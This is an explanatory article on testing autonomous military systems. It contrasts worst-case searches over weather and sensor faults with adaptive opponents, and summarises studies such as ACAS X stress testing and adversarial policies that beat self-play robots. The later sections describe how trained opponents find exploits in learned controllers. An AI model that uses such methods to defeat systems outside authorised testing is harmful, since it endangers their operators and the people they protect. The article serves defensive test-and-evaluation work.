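# Adaptive opponents and worst-case environment search in testing military autonomy

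## What separates a hostile environment from an opponent?

An autonomous military system is a drone, vehicle, vessel or weapon battery whose software reads the sensors and chooses actions without a person steering it from moment to moment. Armed forces test such systems before fielding them, and testers have two broad ways to look for conditions that make a system fail. In worst-case search, an algorithm searches a defined space of weather, terrain, sensor faults and pre-planned threats for combinations that break the system. In testing against an adaptive opponent, a person or program watches the system and works out how to beat it. Engineers call both "adversarial testing", so the results of one are easily mistaken for those of the other. This matters in practice because, under US policy, autonomous weapons should work against "adaptive adversaries".

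### A base-defence system and the vocabulary of testing

A hypothetical autonomous system guards an airfield against small drones. Its software uses data from a radar and several cameras to decide which moving objects are hostile, then sends interceptor drones from a limited stock to knock down the hostile ones. A human supervisor can halt an interception but does not pick the targets. The system under test consists of the hardware, one fixed version of the software, and the supervisor.

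A test run is one trial of that system. Drones approach the airfield, the system responds, and the testers record what got through. A condition is anything in the run that does not depend on what the system does, such as fog, a hill that masks the radar, a dead camera, or a raid that follows a timetable. A test factor is a variable, such as visibility, that the planners set to chosen levels (clear, haze and fog) across many runs to estimate its effect. Five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations, more than most test ranges could run. Design of experiments is the statistical method of choosing which combinations to run and how to analyse the results. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it to get the most information from each test and keep the number of tests down.

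Many runs take place partly or wholly in simulation, where a model replaces some of the real situation. The guidebook distinguishes live simulation (people operating real equipment in the natural environment), virtual simulation (people interacting with simulated entities in a synthetic environment) and constructive simulation (fully simulated forces, usually with some human input). For the airfield, that could mean flying real quadcopters at the fence, having a pilot at a console fly a simulated drone against the real software, or simulating the whole raid on a computer. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

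All this work is meant to support an assurance claim, a stated property of the system together with its scope and assumptions. For example, a claim might be "This software version intercepts single small drones at the required rate when visibility exceeds one kilometre." An assurance case is the structured argument that connects such claims to their evidence.

An attacker's tactic is one course of action, such as a low approach or the use of decoys. A strategy is a rule that says which action to take given what the attacker has observed. For example, an attacker might send a decoy from the north, then send the armed drone from the south if the interceptors chase the decoy, or call the raid off if they stay put. A best response is the strategy that does the most damage to one fixed system. If the base-defence software always sends its nearest interceptor after the first object on the radar,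 the best response will probably exploit that behaviour. Once the developers remove it, a different strategy may become the best response.

### Three questions

*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations* (Young and Kott, 2016) uses the running example of an infantry platoon that clears a building and leaves a handful of small robots and fixed sensors behind to guard it. It describes the intelligent enemy in this setting as "an intruder who can observe the patrolling robots and devise methods of evasion", which is a good starting definition of an opponent. Most of the research it reviewed on robot patrols left this intruder out. The few studies that included one found the problem significantly more complicated.

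Their phrase breaks down into three questions, which a tester can put to anything that appears in a run:

1. Does it observe the system?
2. Does it have a goal that the system's failure serves?
3. Can it change what it does as a result of what it observes?

An opponent observes the system, gains if it fails, and can change its own behaviour in response. A flock of geese near the runway is not an opponent, because although it sees the interceptors and scatters, it gains nothing if the airfield's defence fails. Nor is a commander who has launched a salvo of drones on a fixed course. The commander may be watching closely and may badly want the drones to get through, but can no longer redirect them.

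The third question needs refining because change can happen on two timescales. Adaptation within a run means reacting to the system during a single engagement, as when the pilot sees an interceptor climb and dives behind a hangar. Adaptation between runs means changing strategy after studying earlier engagements. For example, the attackers review the previous night's recordings, notice that the interceptors take a long time to recharge, and plan a second wave for when they are recharging.

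An opponent can adapt within a run without adapting between runs, or the reverse. A pilot who reacts quickly but remembers nothing from earlier runs adapts only within the run. A planner might instead study every engagement and then launch pre-programmed drones with no radio link. This planner adapts only between runs, so each raid viewed alone looks exactly like a script.

### From fog to a red team

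Six things that might appear in a test of the base-defence system show how the answers change by degrees.

| Case | Observes the system? | Has a goal that the system's failure serves? | Changes what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | No | No | No |
| Jamming at random times | No | No | No |
| Scripted attack | No | Only the script's writer does | No |
| Scripted attack with branches | At a few trigger points | Only the script's writer does | Within a run, along branches written beforehand |
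| Trained attacker, strategy then frozen | Throughout the run | Yes, as the score it was trained on | Within a run |
| Red team that studies yesterday's runs | During runs and afterwards | Yes | Within a run and between runs |

Fog is clearly part of the environment. Jamming, which means drowning a radar or radio link in noise, is harder to classify because in war it is usually an enemy action. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as "actively adversarial conditions" and warns that validation under nominal conditions gives no evidence of how a model behaves once an enemy is actively present. The warning is right, but a jammer on a random timer does not put an active enemy into the test. For that, someone has to wait until the interceptors are in the air and then jam their control link. Both tests could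 use the same equipment, frequency and power, and differ only in whether the timing depends on what the system is doing.

A scripted attack is written by a person, and one who knows the system well can make it severe. But nothing the system does during the run changes the script, so the attack counts as a condition rather than an opponent. Researchers who test self-driving cars have found the same limitation. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) criticises scripted attackers as static and unable to respond to the vehicle, and random ones as lacking intent. *Dynasto* (2026) likewise identifies a key limitation in testing with an attacking vehicle whose behaviour is "fixed a priori" and does not react to the system under test.

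Adding branches to a script helps somewhat. A branch such as "if an interceptor launches within ten seconds, the second group turns east" reacts to an observation, and a script with branches is, strictly speaking, already a strategy. But the script can react only to behavior its writer foresaw. If the system does something else, the attack continues unchanged.

Training gives an opponent responses to situations that no one would have the patience to script by hand. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) uses a chase on a small grid to illustrate how this differs from a fixed sequence of moves. The prey represents the system under test and always moves away from the hunter. Ordinary search-based testing looks for one sequence of hunter moves that ends in a capture. It finds that three steps up and two to the left trap the prey in the top left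 corner. But that sequence was found for a single starting position, and the same five moves fail if the prey starts in the top left corner and the hunter starts at the bottom right.

Qin and colleagues therefore searched for a strategy, a mapping from every state of the board to an action. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. The score rewarded the hunter for making the prey break its requirement (do not get caught), provided the hunter followed its own rules. Those rules matter because a hunter that could jump straight onto the prey's square would win every time and testers would learn nothing, just as they would learn nothing about the base-defence system from a simulated drone that can fly through a hangar wall.

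On a four-by-four grid, the trained hunter caught its prey from 163 of the 240 possible starting positions, or about 68%. Hunters with randomly chosen strategies averaged about 10%. With no further training, the same hunter caught a faster prey from 72.5% of the starts. On a ten-by-ten grid, its success rate fell to about 9%, still far above a random hunter's 0.3%. Some of that drop may only reflect the longer chase.

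This reusability helps a development team, which does not have to retrain the attacker after every small design change, but it is also a weakness in an assurance claim. A frozen attacker reacts to the system during a run, but it was trained against an earlier version and will not search for weaknesses introduced by the latest software update. It may not be a best response even to the version it trained against. The hunter failed from 77 of the 240 starts, and a tester cannot tell from that count alone whether the prey was safe there or the training missed a way to win.

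A red team, a group of people who play the opponent, can close that gap if the testers let them. Red teamers who read yesterday's logs can notice that the cameras lose small objects against the treeline at dusk, and plan today's raid around that weakness. The Department of Defense guidebook describes something close to this, called "cyclical vulnerability testing", in which testers vary their attacks and adapt them as they learn more about the system. A red team with one afternoon, no logs and orders to fly the agreed routes has little chance to adapt, so it belongs several rows higher in the table than a red team that can.

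None of this makes conditions unimportant once an opponent is in the test, because opponents act inside them. *Dynasto* combines a trained attacking car with a separate search over the starting positions and speeds of a traffic scene. With the same test budget, the combination found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than a trained attacker alone. ("Valid" here excludes crashes that came from implausible manoeuvres by the attacking car.)

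### One word for every row

The literature applies the word "adversarial" to almost every row of that table, and the Department of Defense guidebook uses it in two senses. In its account of iterative testing, adversarial tests "systematically probe the state space for weaknesses and failures", which describes a search. In its section on adversarial testing, the term means simulated enemy forces and enemy AI. For further reading, that same section refers testers to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), which tests self-driving cars with two methods that don't need an opponent. Covering arrays are compact sets of test cases that include every combination of settings for small groups of variables. Requirement falsification is an automatic search for inputs that make the car break a formally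 stated rule.

A follow-up to that work, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), describes its approach as adversarial testing in the space of scenario configurations, and contrasts it with the usual kind, which alters pixels in images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, uses the terms "adversarial inputs" and "adversarial attacks". Qin and colleagues use the word most broadly, counting traffic lights, road curvature and weather among their adversarial agents. This is harmless in the mathematics, since the same algorithm can choose both the rain and the other car's steering. But it is a badly misleading way to describe what a military system has survived, because a report that the base-defence system "passed adversarial testing" could mean only that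 the system coped with fog.

A difficult environment is not necessarily adversarial, though people hear "adversarial" as a stronger word for "hard". *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a tool called AIProbe. The tool generates varied settings and tasks using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly across the range of each variable. A planner that works independently of the system under test then tries to solve each task. AIProbe attributes the system's failure to the system itself if the planner succeeds, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution either.

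A test can be extremely hard without including an opponent. If more drones attack an airfield than there are interceptors to meet them, the defence may fail however good its software is, even if the drones only follow a fixed timetable. An unskilled red team is still an opponent, even if the system beats it every time.

An opponent can also turn an easy setting into a losing one. Suppose the base-defence software ignores anything below a certain speed to avoid wasting interceptors on birds. An attacker who has worked this out needs only one slow drone on a clear, windless day, which would be the easiest case in a test plan built around weather. Young and Kott saw the same weakness in robots that link sensed patterns directly to actions. They noted that such behaviour can be naive and that an intelligent enemy could exploit it.

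### Who chose the cases?

The three questions do not by themselves settle whether a worst-case search algorithm counts as an opponent. The algorithm uses the result of each run to choose the next case, with failure as its objective, so between runs it behaves much like an opponent. Yet the case it finds may be a particular density of fog combined with a particular camera fault, and no enemy can produce fog on demand. If the algorithm could vary only the weather and the faults, it will also never have tested the slow drone, even after many thousands of runs.

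A record of what happened in the runs is not enough to tell a hostile environment from an opponent. Suppose a test report says that the base-defence system stopped forty raids. The raids may have come from a planner's list drawn up before the software existed, from an algorithm that had already watched ten thousand simulated engagements, or from a red team with last week's logs and permission to try anything within a real attacker's means. In all three cases, the report might describe much the same raids, with the same drones, routes and weather. Even a red team free to choose its own attacks relies on assumptions about the enemy, and the Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that such assumptions may not fully match real threats. Before giving the number any weight, a reader of the assurance case has to ask who or what chose the raids, and what they knew about the system.

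## How does a search for worst-case conditions work?

The simplest way to choose test cases is to run every combination of factor levels, but this soon requires too many runs. Adding a sixth three-level factor to the base-defence system's test would increase the number of runs from 243 to 729. A designed experiment runs only some of those combinations and estimates how much fog lowers the interception rate on average. But an average can hide a failure that occurs in only a few combinations. Engineers have several ways of searching for such failures, and they don't all define "worst" the same way.

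### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. If so, testers can skip most of the grid, provided every small group of conditions occurs together in at least one test. For example, four airfield factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, but the nine runs below contain every pair of levels from different factors.

| Run | Visibility | Wind | Cameras | Scripted raid |
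|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Calm | All working | 1 drone |
| 2 | Clear | Breeze | One dead | 3 drones |
| 3 | Clear | Gale | Two dead | 10 drones |
| 4 | Haze | Calm | One dead | 10 drones |
| 5 | Haze | Breeze | Two dead | 1 drone |
| 6 | Haze | Gale | All working | 3 drones |
| 7 | Fog | Calm | Two dead | 3 drones |
| 8 | Fog | Breeze | All working | 10 drones |
| 9 | Fog | Gale | One dead | 1 drone |

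This is a small covering array. Run 9 combines fog with a gale, and run 3 combines two dead cameras with ten drones. No run combines fog, a gale and two dead cameras, so these runs would miss a failure that needs all three. Covering every three-way combination takes 27 runs.

There is decent evidence for the guess that most failures depend on only a few factors. NIST, the US standards institute, found that one or two parameters caused most software failures across a range of applications, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST's guidance on autonomous vehicles says that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes earlier research in much the same way. If no failure involves more than *t* factors, NIST considers a test set that contains every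 *t*-way combination to be in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing.

That reasoning applies less well to an airfield, for two reasons. Testers have to divide visibility into levels, and a failure that occurs only between 800 and 850 metres may fall between the levels they choose. The array also specifies which conditions occur together but not when they occur, and a camera that fails two seconds after launch may do more harm than one that had not worked all day.

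Recent work on self-driving cars addresses the first problem by adding steps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure in which a covering array selects intervals, random sampling draws exact values from them, and a clustering algorithm picks out representative hazardous cases. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines arrays of pairs or triples with extra cases near the limits of what the car can do. Testers still have no settled way to decide how much coverage is enough, according to earlier research cited in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

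### Falsification

Falsification uses the result of each run to choose the next case, whereas a basic covering array fixes every case before the first run. The testers first turn a requirement into a safety margin, a number that falls as the system gets closer to breaking the requirement and drops below zero when the system breaks it.

Suppose no hostile drone may come within 200 metres of the airfield's fuel store. If the nearest drone in a run gets to 450 metres, the margin is 250 metres; if it gets to 170 metres, the margin is −30 metres. An optimiser varies the conditions to reduce the margin. If thicker haze reduces it from 250 to 120 metres, the next runs use even thicker haze.

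*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes two main families of falsification methods. One uses general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The other grows a tree of simulated states by repeatedly picking a random target state and extending the nearest branch towards it. *Stress testing autonomous racing overtake maneuvers with RRT* used such a tree on racing cars and found several times more crashes than a random strategy. But the tree method needs a measure of how near two states are, and it is unclear what "near" means when a state mixes metres, battery charge and software modes.

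Both families can handle systems far too large for a mathematical proof of safety, but they generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. They also search for the smallest margin, even if the conditions that produce it are far-fetched.

### Boundary search

A tester may care more about where good performance stops than about the worst failure. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to search for that boundary. Despite its name, RAPT does not need an opponent. Naval testing facilities have used it to find environmental conditions that trigger safety faults in unmanned underwater vehicles, according to Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*.

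*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which a vehicle has to reach a waypoint past some obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. The vehicle collides when one obstacle is at 0.80 on the map's horizontal scale. A performance boundary lies between that position and 0.79, where the vehicle has room to avoid the collision but aborts because it estimates that the way round is too long for its fuel.

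RAPT finds such boundaries in two phases. The engineer specifies what may vary (obstacle positions, currents, mission settings) and how to score a run. In the first phase, the tool fits a fast statistical approximation to the completed simulations, then picks new cases where predicted scores vary widely and there are few earlier samples. In the second phase, it groups the results by type of performance and returns pairs of neighbouring cases that fall in different groups. These pairs help with diagnosis because the two runs differ in little besides what changed the outcome.

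Noise blurs the boundary between outcomes because the same scenario can end differently from one run to the next. Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times, with random currents and a drifting navigation system. Three runs of one scenario produced a complete success, a safe run that failed its mission, and a completed mission that broke a safety rule. The researchers then built artificial test functions with the same kind of noise. On these functions, the boundary search outperformed evenly spread samples while the noise was moderate, but it lost its advantage as the blurred zone widened, and eventually it spread its samples just as evenly.

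Part of the remedy was to stop scoring runs as pass or fail. One pair of cases from the pass/fail scores consisted of two nearly identical journeys, one of which happened to clip a no-go area. In a pair based on continuous measures, such as distance from the waypoint, the vehicle made different decisions about when to head for recovery, which made that pair much more informative about the decision software.

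### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification and boundary search can both find failures that require a gust expected only once in a thousand years. Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee and colleagues explain the need for it with the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. A search can almost always produce that crash, but designers learn little from it.

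The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step, a decision-maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the next state of the process depends only on the current state and that action. Unusually, the decision-maker here is the search program, and the system under test is part of the world it acts on. The program's actions are disturbances, meaning anything random in the environment, such as a gust, a sensor error, or another pilot's turn.

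The method also needs a disturbance model, written $p(x \mid s)$, which gives the probability (or probability density) of disturbance $x$ when the simulation is in state $s$. If $E$ is the set of failure states and the run ends at time $T$, the search looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

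In words, among all the sequences that end in failure, find the likeliest. The reward turns this into something a learning program can pursue one step at a time:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. The miss distance matters most before the search has found any failure, because it is then the only sign that one safe run was more promising than another. The reward uses logarithms because the logs of the step probabilities add up to the log of their product, so the most likely path has the largest total reward.

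Suppose three moderate gusts, each with probability 0.1, carry a drone past the interceptors. This path has probability 0.001 and a log score of about −6.9. Another path reaches the same failure through one violent gust of probability 0.0001 and two ordinary steps of probability 0.5, for a log score of about −10.6, so the search ranks it lower. The search does not distinguish severe failures from slight ones. If the failure bonus is large enough, it first finds any failure and then tries only to make the path more likely.

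#### Two ways to solve it

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. The aviation software they wanted to test was a sealed program whose internal state was hidden, so the search controlled the disturbances indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

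Each iteration starts at the root of the tree and works forward. At a moment it has visited before, the search either draws a new seed or reuses the one with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward that has followed that seed, $N$ counts visits to this moment, $n$ counts how often the search has tried that seed there, and $c$ sets the taste for exploration. The second term is large for neglected seeds, so the search keeps checking alternatives to its favourite. A separate rule limits how fast new seeds come in (with the settings in the study, to about 25 after 100 visits), because otherwise the search would never try anything twice. Once it leaves the recorded part of the tree, the search finishes the run with random seeds, adds the result to its averages and starts again. At the end it returns the best sequence it has seen.

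The other solver is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The network took the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians as input and output a probability distribution over accelerations and sensor errors. It found more probable collisions than tree search did, in fewer simulation steps, although part of the difference in probability came from small random errors that tree search left in its paths. Both solvers exploited the fact that the car's software ignored anyone not yet in the road, so it could fail to react in time to people stepping quickly off the kerb. The researchers knew about this flaw and had deliberately kept the car simple, so their experiment is useful for comparing solvers but provides little evidence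 about real cars.

### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues developed the tree search for the most thorough of these early studies. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. When two aircraft converge, ACAS X tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

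For encounters between two aircraft, the team drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model built on radar data from the whole US airspace. Each search ran 2,000 iterations over encounters of up to 50 steps. The search controlled only how the pilots meant to fly. Simulated sensors were perfect, and pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a second set of 100 encounters, where three aircraft converged on one point, it found 25.

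On the same laptop, with the same computing time, ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found no near-collisions, while tree search found more as the time limit grew. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the team chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked the pilots' manoeuvres. The researchers could not tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or the search had missed something.

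Bad timing caused several of the two-aircraft failures. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from underneath the other aircraft. Other near-collisions came from tight turns, pilots who briefly flew against the instruction, and sudden dives or climbs towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged most of these to be very rare in real operations, and usually several things had to go wrong together.

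The most interesting failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so none made room for the others. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it. This is good evidence for the method, because the search had found a real design fault from the software's behaviour alone.

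Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and searched for cases in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was due to replace, did not, and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Those counts are too small and too clustered to rank the two systems (the 28 came from only ten starting situations), though much larger random simulations favour ACAS X. The comparison is more useful for diagnosing why a system fails. In some of the 28, TCAS had alerted the pilots earlier, and ACAS X had alerted them too late as a consequence of its lower rate of unnecessary alerts. A developer could run the same comparison on last month's base-defence software and this month's.

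### Learning from weaker versions

Every search needs some hint of where to look, but a system that almost never fails may provide no useful miss distance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two learned controllers. One drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell over. The search could choose only the starting condition (the shape of the track or the pose of the body), and it received only whether the controller had failed.

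A typical fully trained humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs, more than the controller's entire training took, to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall. Training a program to predict failures requires many examples of failure, so it was impractical to train one on the finished controller.

The controller had fallen often early in training, and the training process had recorded those falls. The researchers trained a neural network on that record to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the finished controller, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the controller failed.

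| Task | Random testing (median runs to first failure) | Guided by the predictor | Median reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These results cover five controllers for each task. The gains in computing time were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, the total search was about 61 times faster than random testing.

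Unlike the methods above, this one can also estimate how often the system fails. If the tester makes dangerous starts ten times more common than they are in the environment, each failure from such a start should count only a tenth as much. In general,

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t,$$

where $p$ is how common a start is in the environment, $q$ is how common it is in the test, and $C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000.

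The method assumes that the finished system fails in the same kinds of situations as its earlier, weaker versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A new kind of failure introduced by the last update would not appear in the old data. The method is also hard to apply to hand-written software, which has no long record of early mistakes.

### Failures that nobody can use

Without added guidance, a search for failures tends to find useless ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. They used the standard method to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. The car could have done nothing about it, and 24 of the 25 were near-repeats.

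To get more variety, they added a bonus for failures whose paths were far from those already found. With the same number of iterations, the search found 15 failures of the old kind and 10 new ones: four in which the lead car did not brake hard enough for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. This was a clear improvement, though most of the failures were still unavoidable.

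A separate experiment looked for collisions that were the car's fault. It used a set of formal driving rules that determine who is responsible for an accident, and counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for long enough. In most of the collisions the search found, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. One was the kind of failure a developer would want to see, in which sensor noise made the car fail to stop for someone who had walked out in front of it.

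Airfield defence has no equivalent of the highway code, so testers of a military system need another way to discard hopeless cases. They could have an independent planner check whether any defence would have worked, as Mehta and colleagues did for other autonomous systems. *ScenePilot* (2026) builds the check into the search. It trains a program to control all the other road users and scores each step for danger to the car under test and for physical feasibility. The training concentrates on situations that are physically possible to survive but that this particular car can't handle.

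A weakness that is harder to fix is that the search covers only what the simulator models. The ACAS X experiments used perfect sensors, so they could not have found a failure that starts with a bad radar reading. The three-aircraft encounters started from a simplified geometry, and the high-turn-rate failures seen with two aircraft did not appear in them. Scoring also limits the results. If the scoring omits wasted interceptors, a boundary search on the base-defence system will not look for the point at which the system starts wasting them.

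The disturbance model is just as important, because it determines what "most likely" means. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average holds course, whatever the car is doing, but noted that real behaviour might depend on where the car is and whether the person is paying attention. Lee and colleagues thought that sudden aggressive manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic and the simulated ones did not. The "most likely failure" is always the most likely only in the simulator used, since a different model would rank the failures differently and could put another one at the top.

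### What "adaptive" means here

In adaptive stress testing, "adaptive" describes the search, which learns from each simulation and gets better at making the system fail. Its final output is a fixed sequence of events. For the airfield, that might be a gust at second 12, a camera dropout at second 15 and a drone turning east at second 20. Replaying the sequence in the same simulator against the same software version produces the same failure every time, which developers need for debugging.

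The neural-network solver complicates this a little. The network reads the state of the simulation and picks the next disturbance, so it reacts within a run and is strictly a strategy, close to the trained attackers that Qin and colleagues built. Some newer driving research uses attackers of that kind. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a generative model steers one hostile car in a simulation where the car under test responds as it goes, so dangerous situations arise from the interaction and not from a collision script. But in adaptive stress testing proper, the reward favours disturbances that are likely to occur by chance, and the search still produces a list of events.

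Such a list soon becomes outdated. *AdvSim* (2021) generated dangerous traffic scenes for several self-driving systems, then tested the scenes found with one system on the others. Scenes were usually most effective against the system they came from. Collecting more scenes is also no substitute for testing against an opponent. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022) points out that a static test set cannot feasibly cover an adversary, whose actions "occur strategically rather than by chance".

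## How is a system tested against an adaptive opponent, and what has that found?

To test a system against an opponent, testers have to give somebody, or some program, the job of beating it. The procedure is much the same for a red team and for a learning algorithm:

1. Freeze the system under test in one version.
2. Fix what the opponent may do, what it may know about the system, and how much time or computing it may spend.
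3. Let the opponent practise against the frozen system and look for a best response.
4. End the practice and measure how the system does on fresh runs.
5. Repair the weaknesses, then repeat the test with a new opponent.

Researchers have done this mostly in games and simulations, and most of the systems they tried came out badly.

### Setting up the contest

Freezing the system turns a hard problem into a familiar one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, model the contest as a Markov game, which works like the Markov decision process in adaptive stress testing except that two players choose actions at each step. Write $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ for the probabilities of the possible next states when, in state $s$, the opponent takes action $a_\alpha$ and the system takes action $a_\nu$. If the system follows a fixed strategy $\pi_\nu$, the opponent faces a world with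 the transition rule

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

When the system is frozen, its behavior becomes a fixed part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the opponent's best strategy. Freezing is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. But the result applies only to the version tested.

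The limits on the opponent's actions need as much care as the system itself. Qin and colleagues, whose hunter chased its prey around a grid, also trained attacking cars in a driving simulator. In one test, the attacker had to be ahead of the car under test when it merged into that car's lane. Without this rule, it could have caused a crash every time by driving into the other car's side. The researchers ranked such rules by priority, so that keeping a minor one could never make up for breaking a major one. After two and a half hours of training, 71% of the attacker's runs ended in a collision. Another seven hours raised that to only 76%.

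Qin and colleagues also worked out when a trained attacker can be reused from a new starting point, where a fixed sequence of moves would probably fail. During training, the attacker learns a value for each state, which estimates how promising that state is. If a new start has almost the same value as one from which the attacker already wins, the attacker should win from there too. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid after training from 100 starting positions. The attacker won from about 97% of starts whose values were roughly similar to those of known wins, and from every start that met the strictest definition of "similar". The proof behind this method assumes that training has come close to the best possible strategy, which testers can rarely confirm for a complicated system.

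Tests give the opponent one of three broad levels of access to the system. The opponent may see only the system's outputs, like someone who flies cheap drones at the airfield fence and films what happens. It may have a copy to practise on, as an enemy would after capturing a unit. Or it may know the system's design and the trained weights of any neural network in it. Even the first level can mean generous access in published experiments. Gleave and colleagues, for example, let their opponents practise against the real system as often as the training budget allowed.

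Testers limit the opponent's computing budget because an opponent with enough computing could become better than the system at everything, and developers would then learn little about any particular weakness. Researchers therefore often report how much training the opponent received as a fraction of the system's own.

Fresh runs matter because when a tester trains five attackers and keeps the one with the best practice score, that score probably reflects luck as well as skill. Even on fresh runs, a better opponent might do more damage than the trained one. The trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much worse the system does against a best response than against a stated reference level of play.

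### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues tested simulated robots that other researchers had trained and published. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, each robot tries to stay on its feet until the other has fallen. The robots had learned by self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps.

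The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the robots had, and had no access to the robots' internals. They received a positive score for a win and a negative score for a loss or a draw. Training each opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent beat the runner 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. The goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also won while on the ground. In Sumo Humans, where falling loses the bout immediately, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one robot fell over trying to tackle it. Kneeling worked less well against the other two robots. The opponent won 62% and 45% of those bouts, which was worse than ordinary trained opponents did.

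The runner had never met an opponent lying on the floor, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would have disrupted it. They used two controls, an opponent that moved at random and one that did nothing. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. In Kick and Defend, where the goalkeeper wins by default if the kicker misses, they won 30% to 50% of the time, so the evidence there is less clear. But most of the robots coped well with behaviour that was merely odd.

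This is the study's most important result for anyone planning a military test. A tester who used only random or motionless opponents would have seen the runner win more than 99% of the time, and could reasonably have called it robust to unusual behaviour. The weakness appeared only when the testing included a deliberate search for it. For the base-defence system, a raid by drones flying erratic routes is a version of the random control, and the system could pass it comfortably but still be easy for an adaptive opponent to beat.

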